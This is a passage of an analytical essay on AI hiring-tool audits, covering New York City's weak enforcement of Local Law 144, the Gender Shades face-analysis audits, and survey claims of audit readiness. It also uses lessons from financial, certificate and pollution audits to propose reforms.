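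*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the review in more detail. The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the city would not have examined an employer that ignored the law and posted nothing.

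New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to find other violators. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even if every call had gone through, complaints would reveal few violations, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about.

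DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had flagged. It said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak argument because the agency had hardly looked for any. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from tougher enforcement, but they report the city's objections as well as its promises.

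Enforcement may now be getting tougher. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP this year, and the mayor has given the agency more money, staff and technical expertise. In a client alert of 17 November, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The alert shows that the agency has become more active, but much of the activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions, so it isn't yet evidence that employers will face penalties under the hiring law.

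### Audits that did and didn't change products

The clearest case of an audit improving AI products came from researchers with no legal power. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Their paper, *Gender Shades*, named the companies.

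Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to 2% at Microsoft, from 35% to 17% at IBM and from 35% to 4% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23%. Publicity is the most likely explanation for the improvement, since an industry-wide improvement should have reached Amazon and Kairos too. But five companies are too few for proof, and the three that improved may have trained their software with this particular test in mind.

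Publicity had less effect on Amazon. The company disputed the researchers' methods and went on selling its face recognition service to police. It suspended police use in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

The effects of New York's law are less clear. One employer posted an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups and then took it down. The *Null Compliance* researchers asked the employer about the missing report and got no answer, so the public can't tell whether it repaired the tool, stopped using it or just hid the result. Another employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere, so the law changed its behaviour only in the city.

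### What gives an audit force

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, sets out a process for companies to audit their own AI systems. The auditors define the audit's scope and the principles the system should meet, map the people involved, collect the documents, test the system, and compare the results with the principles. They do this before release, while the company can still change or abandon the product cheaply. The process is sensible, but the paper illustrates it with invented cases, so it provides no evidence that companies act on the findings.

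In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane, Steed, Raji and colleagues compared audit work by academics, journalists, regulators, campaigners, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some of it led to accountability. Besides good methods, it mattered who commissioned the audit, who learned the results and whether anyone could make the company respond.

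Four conditions seem to matter most: clear criteria, access to the system, publication and someone with the power to act. Local Law 144 specifies what auditors must measure but sets no limit for judging the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also imposes no duties on the vendor, which usually holds the evidence the auditor needs.

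Published audits can also be hard to find, and some disappear. The Cornell students often failed to find an audit even after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law calls for a new audit every year. They recommend that future laws require a central public archive, a standard format, version numbers for the tools and the preservation of old audits.

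An archive would make bad results easier to find, which would give employers another reason to avoid producing them. The city would have to make disclosure the better choice for employers, either by creating a realistic chance of a large fine for staying silent or by limiting how far others can use a published audit against an employer that promptly fixes the problem. Those limits could deprive rejected applicants of evidence, so they should apply only when someone independent has checked the fix.

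The face-analysis audits changed how three companies behaved, even though nobody enforced the findings. Those audits had other advantages, since the tests were easy to understand, the companies were famous and customers could choose a competitor. By contrast, a job applicant who dislikes an employer's screening agent can only apply elsewhere, possibly to a company that uses the same agent.

### Claimed and demonstrated readiness

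Companies are more confident about audits than their own answers justify. The claim that 74% of enterprises call themselves audit-ready but only 27% are comes from a July survey in which respondents assessed their own companies. According to Schellman's *New Report* (2026), the 27% is the share who described their AI governance programmes as fully mature, but a company can pass many audits without a fully mature programme.

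Schellman, which sells AI audits, commissioned the survey, and the research company Researchscape ran it from 13 April to 11 May 2026. The 525 respondents were US professionals involved in AI governance at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in annual revenue. Researchscape didn't weight the results to match US companies as a whole.

Other answers in the survey are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy. Even if all of them said they could pass an audit, another 17% of the sample must have said so without a policy. Only 44% had procedures for AI incidents, so at least 30% claimed to be ready without them. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an AI policy, would stop many of the companies without one at the first stage of the audit.

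In a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, 78% of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. This finding can be compatible with Schellman's despite the apparent contradiction, because someone can expect to pass and still have doubts. If both surveys had asked the same people, at least 52% would have given both answers. The wording of the question may therefore explain much of the difference, and neither survey measures how many companies would pass.

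Some evidence suggests that reviews affect decisions once companies carry them out. In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that controls weren't keeping up with deployment. The survey covered 202 decision-makers at large US public companies (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Almost all the companies (98%) had a formal AI policy, but 47% of respondents said their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline. Of the companies that put AI systems through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment.

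EY sells such reviews, and the executives were describing their own companies. Some of the problems may have been trivial. Even so, a company can verify this kind of effect far more easily than general readiness, because it can list the launches that a review delayed, changed or stopped.

### Do weak audits give cover to bad systems?

Some critics argue that a poor audit is worse than none, because it lets a company present an untested system as a safe one. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the audits lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers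 found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

An employer may stop asking questions about a hiring tool that has passed an audit, and a rejected applicant may decide not to complain. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so critics haven't shown that audits lead employers to keep bad tools longer. But vendors have an obvious incentive to seek lenient audits, which cost less than repairing a model and are just as useful in marketing.

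Defenders of compulsory audits reply that other kinds of audit also began badly. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, a US drug company, was found to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had trusted the paperwork without inspecting the stock. Afterwards, the profession made it standard practice to watch companies count their stock and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. After Enron, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors' work.

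Security audits have improved in a similar way. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued digital certificates, which browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It had passed its outside audits, but in 2011 attackers broke in and issued false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. Major browser makers later required companies to record new certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for false ones.

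The best evidence for the defenders comes from pollution audits. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories got their environmental audits. Normally a factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

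New York could copy much of this. A city inspector could recalculate a sample of impact ratios from employers' original records, as a second team in Gujarat remeasured the same chimneys. This would catch random scores, missing applicants and arithmetic errors, but it would miss any tool that employers had not declared.

Errors in an AI audit are harder to discover than errors in a financial audit, which weakens the comparison with finance. False accounts tend to come to light when a company runs out of money, and the people who lose money have lawyers and a strong reason to find out why. An AI agent that screens job applicants can reject the wrong people for ten years without anyone noticing, because each applicant sees only her own rejection and the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Financial audits improved through reforms that followed scandals, but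 this kind of reform will be slower for hiring tools unless somebody looks for failures.

Financial audits are also easier than AI audits, because two accountants can count the same cash and agree, while two auditors of a hiring tool may reasonably choose different measures. Even so, decades of reform haven't made financial audits reliably good. US inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many of those audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

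The history of auditing is therefore a fair reason to repair Local Law 144 instead of abandoning it, but no reason to expect the law to improve by itself. The most useful repair would be to make every employer that screens applicants with software file a short declaration with the city, giving reasons if it thinks the law doesn't apply. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires companies to justify the controls they leave out. Inspectors could pick declarations at random and ask to see the software, and an employer that hadn't filed one would then be clearly in breach.
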